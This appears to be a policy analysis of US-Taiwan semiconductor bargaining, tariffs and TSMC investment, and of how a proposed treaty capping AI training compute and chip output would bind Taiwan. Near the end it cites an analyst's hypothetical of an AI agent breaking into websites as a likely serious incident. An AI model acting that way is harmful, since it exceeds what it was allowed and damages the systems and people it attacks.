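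Taiwan won better terms on chips themselves. The Commerce Department has been investigating chip imports since April 2025 under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets it recommend tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The memorandum gives Taiwanese companies duty-free quotas if Washington imposes such a tariff. A company building an American plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity during the approved construction period and 1.5 times the new capacity once the plant is finished. It would pay a reduced rate on anything above the quota. The European Union, by comparison, had negotiated a 15 percent ceiling on tariffs on its chips.

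Suppose a company's new American plants make 100 chips a year. It may import another 150 duty-free, so it can sell 250 in the United States, 40 percent of them made there. The construction quota implies the same share, since a planned capacity of 100 allows imports of 250. A company can therefore avoid the duty entirely only if its new American plants make, or will make, at least 40 percent of the chips it sells in the country. The fact sheet does not explain the multiples, but the threshold matches the share that Lutnick was publicly demanding that month. TSMC's American plants might reach it for AI processors around 2030, if the company keeps to its plans.

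The second agreement, on trade, followed in February. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers, accept cars built to American safety standards and ease its restrictions on American beef and pork, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. It also plans to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and industrial equipment between 2025 and 2029, or about $17 billion a year. By comparison, Taiwan put its 2025 trade surplus with the United States at $150.1 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the agreement will do much to reduce the American deficit.

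Some of these purchases suit Taiwan anyway. It buys part of its natural gas from Qatar under long-term contracts and wants to shift some of those purchases to the United States because Gulf supplies have become riskier. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, gave this reason for a planned $4.4 billion investment in an Alaskan gas project that Trump has championed, according to Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane*.

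### The demand for 40 percent

On the day of the January deal, Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States. He warned that tariffs on Taiwan would probably rise to 100 percent if this did not happen, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026).

Cheng responded on Taiwanese television on 8 February that she had told the Americans very clearly that moving 40 percent was impossible and that the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported. She ruled out relocating the science parks where Taiwan's chip companies cluster, but offered to help the United States build similar ones. Taiwanese companies would invest more abroad only if "we remain firmly rooted in Taiwan", according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity*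 (2026).

By early December Washington had not carried out the threat. Dependence on the chips is one likely reason, since a 100 percent tariff on them would fall heavily on Nvidia, Apple and the companies building data centres. But Lutnick may only have wanted more investment, which TSMC provided in July. Taiwan's voters also strengthened Cheng's position. Many Taiwanese believe the chip industry protects them, so any government that gave it away would lose votes at the next election. Cheng could not have moved a science park in secret, the way Chiang Ching-kuo closed a reactor in 1977.

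### The July pledge and the tariffs now in force

On 16 July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion, which brought its total for the United States to $265 billion and the number of planned fabs and packaging plants to 12. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January agreement for the investment. Wei said in the same release that the money was to meet strong multi-year demand from American customers. Demand probably explains the size of the investment better than tariffs do, but the tariff threat better explains why so much of it is in Arizona, since customers had shown little willingness to pay extra for American-made chips.

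The sums announced in January and July also overlap. If the July pledge resulted from the January agreement, it presumably counts towards the $250 billion, and adding the two would overstate what Taiwan gave. In early September Lutnick said he expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

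The tariff that Taiwan had bargained down lost its legal basis in February, when the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration has been rebuilding them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs if an investigation finds unfair foreign practices.

The first investigation, into goods made with forced labour, led to tariffs on 60 economies, including a 10 percent duty on some Taiwanese goods from 24 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Taiwan and the European Union are in the lowest tariff band, and 2,231 Taiwanese products are exempt, according to Taiwan's economy ministry in UDN's *美232半導體關稅* (2026).

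The second investigation, into excess industrial capacity, produced a proposal on 25 November. It would set maximum rates of 20 to 40 percent for 14 economies but keep to the lower rates in existing trade deals, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan's proposed rate is 15 percent "without stacking", so an importer would pay the ordinary tariff or 15 percent, whichever is higher. On a product with an ordinary tariff of 6 percent, the importer would pay 15 percent in total, not 21. The new duty would also not be added to the forced-labour duty.

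The 15 percent rate is still a proposal. Washington will take comments and hold a hearing in January, and Cheng expects the final rate in early 2027, according to Infobae's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026). Until then, the tariff on the affected goods is 10 percent. Taiwan's government hopes to secure the 15 percent rate, though it is higher than what its exporters pay today, because the alternative could be higher still. Cheng says the agreements will not change. Taiwan's legislature must also review the trade agreement before it takes effect.

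These duties affect only a little over 20 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Chips and other technology products make up more than 70 percent. Washington has threatened a general Section 232 tariff on them since 2025 but has still not announced it, so Taiwan's quotas are a concession on a tariff that does not yet exist. Other Section 232 relief, including for car parts, wood products and metal in aircraft parts, has been taking effect since May.

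| Date | Washington asked for | Taiwan asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TSMC plants in the United States | Relief from threatened chip tariffs | TSMC pledged $100 billion more |
| April–August 2025 | A smaller trade deficit | A lower general tariff | Rate of 32%, then 10%, then 20%; chips and servers exempt |
| September 2025 | A "50-50" split of chip production | No relocation | Taiwan refused and got no security guarantee |
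| January–February 2026 | Investment, purchases and open markets | 15% without stacking; favourable chip terms | Each side got most of what it asked for |
| January–February 2026 | 40% of the chip supply chain | To keep the newest technology at home | Taiwan refused; no 100% tariff followed |
| July 2026 | More American plants | Continued favourable treatment | TSMC pledged another $100 billion |
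| November 2026 | A new legal basis for tariffs | The 15% already agreed | Washington proposed 15%; decision due in 2027 |

The 2025 formula gives a rough measure of the tariff Taiwan avoided. By Taiwan's figures, its 2025 surplus with the United States was $150.1 billion, or 76 percent of its $198.3 billion in exports there. The formula halves that share, which gives a tariff of 38 percent. The American deficit with Taiwan passed $147.6 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). Trump had called such deficits a national emergency, yet he lowered Taiwan's rate as its surplus grew. The court ruling and Taiwan's concessions contributed to this, but so did American AI companies' urgent need for the hardware that makes up most of the deficit.

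### Why Taipei has not threatened to withhold chips

Taiwan's government did not publicly threaten to stop selling chips to the United States in any of these disputes. The most obvious reason is that a one-week stoppage would have cost Taiwan more than it stood to gain in a year. The January agreement reduced the general tariff by 5 percentage points on perhaps $40 billion of annual exports, which saves importers and exporters about $2 billion a year between them. TSMC sells about $30 billion of chips a quarter to North American customers, or $2.3 billion a week.

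A threat might have made more sense against the 40 percent demand, where Taiwan had far more at stake, but American officials would have had little reason to believe it. The United States could have answered by withholding arms, tools or spare parts, and Taiwan would have been threatening the only country likely to defend it.

TSMC's ownership and its promises to customers make it even harder for Taiwan to threaten to withhold chips. TSMC is a private company with mostly foreign shareholders, and Taiwan's government owns only about 6 percent. Its managers spent decades persuading customers that a foundry would never favour one of them or use their orders against them. If Taipei held back Nvidia's chips over a tariff dispute, every customer would have to treat TSMC as a political risk. Despite its small stake, the government still has some control because it can require export licences.

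A threat would also encourage customers to find other suppliers. In Ketagalan Media (2026), an online magazine about Taiwan, the engineer Tang Meng Kit compares Taiwan with the Confederacy in 1861. The American South grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton and withheld it to press Britain and France to intervene in the Civil War. When British mills ran down their stocks, mass unemployment followed in Lancashire, but the British government stayed out of the war and merchants found cotton in Egypt and India. Russia made a similar mistake with natural gas in 2022. Europe suffered badly at first, then bought gas elsewhere.

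Tang acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a farmer in Egypt can plant cotton within a season, whereas a leading-edge fab takes years to build and may never match TSMC's yields. A Taiwanese embargo would therefore have more time to work than the Confederate one had. But fabs are already under construction in Arizona, and fear of a second embargo would lead American companies to accept the extra cost of American-made chips.

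Taiwan also gets some of the benefit of its chip position without making threats. American officials know how much damage a stoppage would do, and they exempted chips from the reciprocal tariffs in April 2025 without Taiwan threatening an embargo. A threat would have added little to what they knew and would have angered Trump.

### The curbs on South Africa

Taiwan tried once in this period to use chip exports to pressure a much weaker country, South Africa. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had downgraded the official status of Taiwan's representative office and had been pressing Taiwan to move it out of Pretoria, the administrative capital. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's trade authorities announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would need prior approval. They cited national security and gave 60 days' notice.

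Taiwan suspended the plan within days, after South Africa asked for talks. South African officials had also pointed out that their country supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers use. The plan can have delayed few if any shipments, because the notice period had barely begun.

Taipei could make this threat at little risk because South Africa buys few Taiwanese chips and does not protect Taiwan. South Africa also could not respond by building its own leading-edge fab. The dispute was partly about Taiwan's status as a state, on which Taiwanese governments are usually less willing to compromise than on trade. Even so, the threat produced only an offer to talk.

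The episode shows that Taiwan's government can quickly turn a licensing rule into a threat without TSMC's consent. It is much weaker evidence that Taiwan could use that power against the United States, because Taiwan risked little by threatening South Africa and still backed away almost immediately.

### The dispute over the silicon shield

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, presents American dependence as a reason for partnership. In a November 2026 Foreign Affairs article, "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", he borrowed an image from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argued that the United States needs an advantage over China in every layer and cannot get one without Taiwan.

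Lin's strongest evidence concerns AI servers. According to the summary in UDN's *投書國際期刊！林佳龍直指美國「AI雄心」有賴台灣*, Taiwanese companies assemble about 90 percent of the world's supply, and one of them, Hon Hai, has about 40 percent of the market. American plants would take years to match this and would still meet only a small part of American demand. Lin also offered to work with Washington on cybersecurity and testing standards for AI.

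David Feith, a former National Security Council official, likewise expects the United States to rely on Taiwanese hardware for many years. Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that Feith, speaking in Taipei, dismissed rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months. But he also warned that Taiwan was spending too little on defence given its wealth and the danger it faces. American need for chips may give Washington a reason to help, but Taiwan would still need its own drones and missiles until help came.

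The State Department's response to Lin was friendly but cautious. It called Taiwan a global leader in several fields and welcomed TSMC's latest $100 billion, according to Voice of America (2026). The quoted statement did not repeat Lin's word "indispensable" or mention defence. Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure chip supply chains. The State Department lists 25 signatories to the initiative's declaration and lists Taiwan separately as a "Non-Signatory Participant". Taiwan's chips have won it a place in the group, but not the formal standing that countries with far smaller chip industries have.

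Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, accepts that chip plants in Arizona should make the United States safer. But he worries that TSMC's investment could come to seem like a "large bribe" that gives Americans an economic interest in defending Taiwan, and that this could draw them into a war with a nuclear-armed China that cares far more about the island.

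Goldstein's view is stronger if the aim of fighting would be to save the chip supply. A war could ruin the fabs even if American forces won, so chips alone are a poor reason to fight, though they remain a good reason to prevent a war. His claim about Arizona is weaker. The plants would give Americans jobs and investments linked to TSMC, but they would also reduce the damage from losing Taiwan. If the second effect is larger, the plants should make it easier for Washington to stay out of a war.

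Taiwan's chip industry might also fail to deter Beijing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that taking the island could let China wipe out America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. The more American AI depends on Taiwan, the more China could gain from an attack, even if it captured no working fabs. China's economy would suffer too, but a government that believed it was losing the AI race might accept that. Ava Shen of the consultancy Eurasia Group told CNBC that Beijing pays more attention to the military balance and American support for Taiwan's defence than to trade deals. If she is right, chips deter China mainly by making American intervention more likely.

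An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that others can turn Taiwan's strength into leverage against it. The events of 2025 and 2026 support this. Chip exports raised Taiwan's tariff under the April formula, and they are the reason Lutnick demanded half and then 40 percent of the supply chain. Washington would not have pressed Taiwan for $250 billion without its chip industry. The essay proposes an "AI shield", under which Taiwan would also become essential to AI infrastructure, research and governance. This might win Taiwan more friends, but it could also give larger countries more to demand.

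Others think Taiwan can give up factories without losing much influence. In Ketagalan Media, the lawyer Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos argues that Taiwan's real asset is its engineers and their ability to develop new processes. He compares Arizona to a factory making last year's phones while Taiwan makes the current model and designs the next. On this view, plants abroad would strengthen Taiwan's position by giving American investors, workers and politicians a stake in its stability.

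This explains why Taipei refused to move its newest technology yet accepted so much investment in Arizona. But ordinary capacity probably matters more than this explanation implies. A large Arizona supply of the older chips that most AI systems use would protect American developers even if Taiwan kept the newest node. Know-how would still matter for repairs and future generations of chips, but an American president deciding whether to risk war would think first about whether data centres could get chips that year.

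Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, rejects the claim that Washington is hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry, which he says is doing better than ever. For now he is right. Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by more than 12 percent in 2026, and exports in the first ten months were 47.7 percent higher than a year earlier. But these figures reflect the AI boom and are little help in predicting how much leverage Taiwan will have in 2030, when the American plants should be much larger.

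### Avoiding an answer

Clients of the United States can also avoid giving a clear answer to its demands. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, the political scientist Dong Jung Kim (2025) calls this "demand evasion" when the patron repeats a demand on a strategic issue and the client avoids answering without provoking punishment. Most earlier research asked why clients accept or reject demands.

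Cheng publicly and unambiguously refused the 40 percent demand, so her reply was not evasion in this sense. But Taiwan has not said how large a share of leading-edge production could eventually go abroad, or when. The N-2 rule helps it avoid committing itself, because officials can enforce the rule strictly, count nodes generously or let an exception pass without announcing a change of policy. The government can describe the American plants as TSMC's commercial decisions, and TSMC can say that its plans depend on customers.

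Lutnick's demand for forty percent of the supply chain is vague, since it could refer to wafers, revenue, factories or workers. This makes it easy for both governments to cite TSMC's pledges as progress without settling the matter. Trump can announce a new figure while Taiwan gains time to expand at home. TSMC's last $100 billion pledge had no firm schedule, so American officials will find it hard to accuse Taiwan of missing a deadline.

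Kim's definition also requires that the patron not punish the client, and Taiwan's chips probably helped it avoid punishment. A broad chip tariff would have hurt American buyers while the new plants were unfinished. That protection will weaken as the plants open. If Washington then imposes the Section 232 tariff with the quotas agreed in January, customs officers will need to know each company's American capacity, and any company below 40 percent will have to pay the tariff.

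## Applying AI limits to Taiwan itself

So far Taiwan and the United States have bargained over where Taiwanese companies build and what tariffs they pay. An AI limit would reach further into the chip industry, because someone would have to count the chips and perhaps reduce their number. No government has publicly asked Taiwan for this. The fullest description of what such a request might include comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task).

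*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the institute, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The paper acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist and treats its own numbers as guesses, but the draft is detailed enough for a reader to work out what Taiwan would have to accept.

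### What Taiwan would have to do

Under the draft, a developer could train a model with up to 10^22 calculations without telling anyone. It would need permission for anything between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not go above 10^24. This limit is low. The introduction's example of a run with 10,000 chips for 90 days would use about thirty times as many calculations as the limit allows, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24.

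The ceiling would restrict Taiwan less than the United States, because the leading American developers train much larger models than anyone in Taiwan, but it would still affect Taiwan. In 2025 Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn (Hon Hai) announced plans for a data centre in Taiwan with 10,000 AI chips. At the speeds in the earlier example, the data centre could pass 10^24 calculations in about three days.

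To prevent hidden training runs, governments would gather AI chips in places that inspectors can visit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly because 16 H100s would need about a week to do 10^22 calculations but two years to do 10^24. Each government would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

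These rules would create a lot of work in Taiwan, whose companies assemble most of the world's AI servers. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack exceeds the limit, so a factory that ships racks every day would constantly need new approvals.

Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's leaders could cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand a little. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because TSMC makes most AI chips on its 5 nm family, probably in only two or three plants. Some newer AI chips use 3 nm, which adds a few more plants.

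TSMC's customers would not want foreign officials near their designs. One way round this would be to follow the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors stayed outside the factory gates, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. Packaged AI chips are easy to recognise by their large stacks of memory, so inspectors could do most of the counting at the packaging plants. They would still need some of the fab's records to check that no processors had been packaged elsewhere.

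A ban on research might hurt Taiwan most. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms, because each year better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. They would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, so TSMC would have to stop or drastically limit its work on new nodes. Taiwan keeps its lead over Arizona because TSMC introduces each node in Taiwan first. If the nodes stopped advancing, Arizona would eventually catch up.

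### Adhering without signing

Under the draft, only members could make AI chips or own them in large numbers, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking tools to anyone else. If these rules applied to Taiwan as a non-member, the treaty would close the fabs that its own members rely on. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, without signing the agreement.

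The idea of applying AI limits to Taiwan itself comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan considers itself bound by the treaty and accepts inspections through a three-way arrangement with Washington and the IAEA, although most governments do not regard it as a party. The precedent is less helpful than it looks, because an AI arrangement would have no earlier commitment to build on and would involve Beijing from the start. Taiwan's government signed the nuclear treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so the confidential assurance that Washington sought in 1978 would have preserved an existing obligation.

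Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip supply chains, is a more recent example. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a joint statement in which Taiwan supported the principles of the initiative's declaration. The declaration had nine signatories at the time, and Taiwan was one of five non-signatory participants, according to TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China*. Many others have signed since, Voice of America reports, but Taiwan's status has not changed.

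So Taiwan can join an international arrangement through a joint statement with Washington. But Pax Silica is weak evidence that Taiwan would accept limits in the same way. At the initiative's summit in June, a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Taiwan already sells most of its AI chips to such partners, so it gives up little by agreeing. China also takes no part in Pax Silica, whereas it would help lead the coalition in the draft treaty.

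### The demands of 1977 and their AI counterparts

Most of these demands resemble something that Washington asked of Taiwan's nuclear establishment in 1977.

| Demand in 1977 | Nearest AI demand | What is different now |
|---|---|---|
| Put all nuclear sites and materials under the agreement with Washington | Declare AI chip output and all large clusters | The records include American companies' orders |
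| Give American inspectors unlimited access | Admit inspectors to fabs, packaging plants and data centres | They could learn trade secrets, and some might be Chinese |
| Suspend the research reactor | Cap AI chip output | American companies buy most of the output |
| Hand over plutonium | Send chips only to approved sites | The chips are valuable and already have buyers |
| End work towards weapons-usable material | Stop training above 10^24 calculations and research on better AI chips | TSMC's future products depend on the chip research |
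| Avoid anything American officials judged useful for a bomb | Accept rules that the coalition can tighten later | Beijing would share in the decisions |

According to Burr, American officials in 1977 also wanted to reorient Taiwan's nuclear research towards producing power. The equivalent today would be to redirect fabs from AI processors to chips for phones and cars. Changing INER's work hurt no American company, but redirecting TSMC's fabs would reduce Nvidia's sales and the computing power available to American AI developers, even if Taiwan complied perfectly.

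### When a threat is worth making

A threat can change Taiwan's conduct only if Washington would rather carry it out than drop the matter, and Taiwan would rather give way than take the risk. In symbols:

V > K

q × L > C

V is what Taiwan's compliance is worth to Washington, and K is what Washington would lose by carrying out the threat. The second condition is the rule from the introduction, with q instead of p for the threat's credibility. L is what Taiwan would lose if the threat were carried out, and C is what it would lose by complying. Taiwanese officials can estimate V and K themselves. If K is far larger than V, they will put q close to zero, however large L is.

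A limit can also cause Washington losses when it works. Its net value is V = B − E, where B is the benefit of the limit and E is the loss from the limit itself. Washington incurs K only if its threat fails and it has to act, but it incurs E whenever the threat succeeds. E was close to zero in 1977, whereas a cap on chips would make it large.

The numbers below are invented to show how the conditions work. American and Taiwanese losses are on separate scales, since neither condition compares one with the other.

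For 1977, suppose ending the suspicious nuclear work was worth 20 points to Washington and the limit itself had no downside, so V was 20. American companies would have lost 2 points if nuclear exports stopped. Taiwan would have lost 40 points if its power reactors ran short of fuel, and 10 by complying. If Taiwan thought there was an 80 percent chance that Washington would carry out its threat, q × L was 32, and both conditions hold easily.

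That calculation omits the option of promising to stop and then continuing in secret. If Washington had only a 20 percent chance of finding the hidden work, the expected loss from cheating was 0.2 × 32, or 6.4 points, compared with a 10-point loss from honest compliance. This may help explain why the threats produced promises much more readily than they ended the programme.

A cap on chip output would be harder to evade. A leading-edge fab is enormous and has very few possible suppliers and customers, and TSMC publishes quarterly accounts, so the company could not hide a large share of its production for long. Smugglers might still divert smaller numbers of finished chips.

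For 2026, let 100 American points stand for the complete loss of Taiwan's chips, and 100 Taiwanese points for the loss of self-government. Suppose Washington wants Taiwan to cut its output of AI chips by a third. An administration very frightened of AI might value the cut at 40 American points. If American companies would lose 15 points from having fewer chips, V is 40 − 15 = 25. Taiwan's losses, from lower sales and a weaker claim on American protection, might come to 20 Taiwanese points.

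A more modest demand would be for Taiwan to declare its output and admit inspectors. Suppose this is worth 6 points to Washington but harms American companies by 1 point, through delays and exposed secrets. V is then 5, and C might be 3.

An output cap could cost Taiwan less than it first appears. Customers already want more AI chips than TSMC can make, so TSMC could raise its prices under a cap. If it sold 20 percent fewer chips at 25 percent higher prices, its revenue would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and its American customers would pay the same amount for fewer chips. TSMC might therefore mind the cap less than Nvidia would.

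### Four threats today

For each demand, the table tests four threats: a ban on buying Taiwan's chips, a tariff, a delay in arms sales and a denial of chipmaking tools. The tariff and the tool denial each have a severe and a milder form. A threat works only if q × L is more than 20 for the output cap and more than 3 for inspections.

| Threat | K if the US had other chip suppliers | K today | L | q × L, output cap | q × L, inspections |
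|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip embargo | 5 | 100 | 60 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 |
| 100% tariff on chips and servers | 3 | 15 | 20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 |
| Tariff on other goods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Arms delay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |
| Denial of all tools, parts and software | 5 | 90 | 60 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 |
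| Denial of tools for new fabs | 1 | 8 | 15 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |

In this example, American dependence on Taiwanese chips makes the chip embargo twenty times as harmful to Washington. If the United States had other suppliers, the harm would be 5 points against a V of 25. Taiwan might then put q at 50 percent, raising q × L to 30, and would adopt the cap. Dependence also makes the threat to withhold all tools, parts and software not credible, but it doesn't affect threats to impose a tariff on bicycles or delay missile deliveries.

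The threats that would hurt Washington least, a tariff on other goods and an arms delay, are believable but too weak to win an output cap. Either could be enough to get inspectors into the fabs. A 100 percent tariff on chips would be a less effective threat for getting inspections, because Washington would lose 15 points by punishing a refusal over something worth only 5. Taiwan would have good reason to think Washington was bluffing, though it might take the same tariff more seriously if Washington were demanding a cap.

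The figure for arms delay overstates Washington's leverage because it assumes that Taiwan would get its weapons if it complied, whereas Trump has made the current package depend on China. If the chance of delay were 60 percent even when Taiwan complied, refusing would raise it by only 20 points, to the 80 percent in the table. The threat would then be worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is too little to make Taiwan accept even inspections.

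Washington could combine threats. An arms delay, a tariff on other goods and a denial of tools for new fabs add up to 17.9 points, short of the 20 needed for the cap. Adding a 100 percent chip tariff would bring the total to 25.9. But carrying out all four would lose Washington 23.7 of the 25 points it hoped to gain. If it valued the cap at 38 instead of 40, the package would no longer be worth carrying out, and officials in Taipei would probably notice how small the margin was. Washington might lose less by guaranteeing TSMC a good price for its remaining chips. If that reduced Taiwan's loss from complying from 20 to 14, the first three threats would be enough.

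Unlike the other milder threats, withholding tools from new fabs would itself slow the growth of chip production, so Washington would get part of the limit it wanted even if Taiwan refused. For a government that really wanted fewer AI chips, the 8 points in the table therefore overstate the downside of this threat. Washington would need Dutch and Japanese help to block the most important machines, and existing fabs would carry on as before.

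Different guesses would change some of these results, especially those for the chip tariff and the tools for new fabs. It is much harder to think of plausible numbers that would make an American chip embargo believable, or a delayed missile order painful enough that Taiwan would cut its main export.

### If Washington accepts the same limits

If Congress first barred American developers from training models with more than 10^24 calculations, the developers would need far fewer chips for training. They would still want chips to run existing models, which the draft treaty allows. American law would then cause much of the limit's cost, and a cap on TSMC would add less to it. In the example, E might fall from 15 to 5, which would raise V to 35.

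Washington would also regain some of its power as a customer, because a shared limit would reduce the demand for chips. The harm an embargo would do to the United States might fall from 100 points to 40. The threat would be more credible than before, but still doubtful because 40 is more than 35.

Taiwan could comply more easily if Samsung and Intel faced the same cap. Its leaders could also tell voters that Taiwan was sharing a burden rather than giving in to an American demand. Suppose this cut C from 20 to 12. The three cheaper threats would then succeed even if lower demand halved the value of new fabs to Taiwan, because they would total 14.15.

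But if the world needs fewer new chips, it also has less reason to protect Taiwan. Taipei might worry about this more than about lost sales, in which case C could rise instead of falling. Taipei would probably want a firmer American security commitment in return than the vague guarantee Lutnick suggested in 2025.

American politics makes shared limits unlikely for now. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News the same week that both he and Xi wanted regulations, so his position is not entirely clear. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development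 and ban superintelligence.

### If Washington exempts itself

The nuclear precedent is closer to this case. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when it told Taiwan not to build one. It could similarly forbid large training runs in Taiwan while American companies continued theirs. This ban would not hurt American developers and would hurt Taiwan only a little, so a threat that the United States could carry out with little harm to itself might be enough. But the ban would achieve very little, because the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies.

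The United States cannot easily exempt itself from a cap on chips, because American companies are TSMC's main customers. It could try to protect them by cutting other customers' shares first. TSMC would lose little money, because American companies would buy the chips that others gave up. But Taiwan would lose goodwill in Europe and Japan, and the world's supply of AI chips would not shrink until the cuts reached American buyers.

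American officials might instead cap production in Taiwan and leave the Arizona fabs free to expand. Taiwan's government would probably see this as a new version of Lutnick's demand for 40 percent of the supply chain, since it would lose both sales and protection to a competitor in the United States. If that raised C to 35 points, even the package of four threats, at 25.9, would fail. American AI companies would suffer too, because the Arizona fabs can still meet only a small part of their demand.

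### Beijing's veto

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and either could veto its decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, on site and in writing, any training run above 10^22 calculations. In Taiwan, a Chinese official could therefore block a company from training on 16 chips for much more than a week.

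China would also gain power over the fabs. Any transfer of AI chipmaking tools, even to a member, would need the Council's unanimous approval, so Beijing could stop ASML from sending a machine to TSMC. No Taiwanese government could easily accept this. Scher and colleagues do not settle who would inspect sites in Taiwan. A three-way agreement like the nuclear one could use inspectors from the coalition's technical body and the United States, but Beijing would have to consent to it.

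Beijing would first object to Taiwan's standing. It considers the island a province and routinely tries to block international support for it, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) notes. China also wants the United Nations, where Taiwan has no seat, to take the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing could claim that its own signature covered Taiwan's fabs. Taipei would reject that, and Washington could hardly accept it without conceding that Beijing had authority over the island.

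Beijing has tolerated less formal arrangements. Taiwan has belonged to APEC since 1991, although none of its presidents has attended a summit. Fair Observer's *Taiwan's Fate* recounts that President Lai Ching-te sent Stan Shih, a co-founder of Acer, for the November meeting in Shenzhen. An AI body could admit Taiwanese officials as representatives of an economy or of Taiwan's chip industry.

Beijing has reasons to want such a compromise. Inspections at TSMC would show China how many chips American companies were getting, and a cap would limit its main rival's supply. The draft would also presume approval for chip sales between members, so Chinese companies could buy advanced AI chips that American export controls now deny them. China might therefore want Taiwan's factories in the system while refusing to deal with Taiwan's government as a member.

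### The US–China AI dialogue

Washington and Beijing are far from discussing terms like these. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, but the White House gave no starting date for it and did not define the incidents.

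The channel would have a narrow purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

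The talks had advanced slightly by November. Scott Bessent, who leads them for the United States, said the dialogue now existed and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, Xi told Trump that they should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Outlook India reports that China's account of that meeting mentioned no binding AI agreement.

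On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find this agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Even if it were a firm promise, it would limit how armies use AI but not the training of large models.

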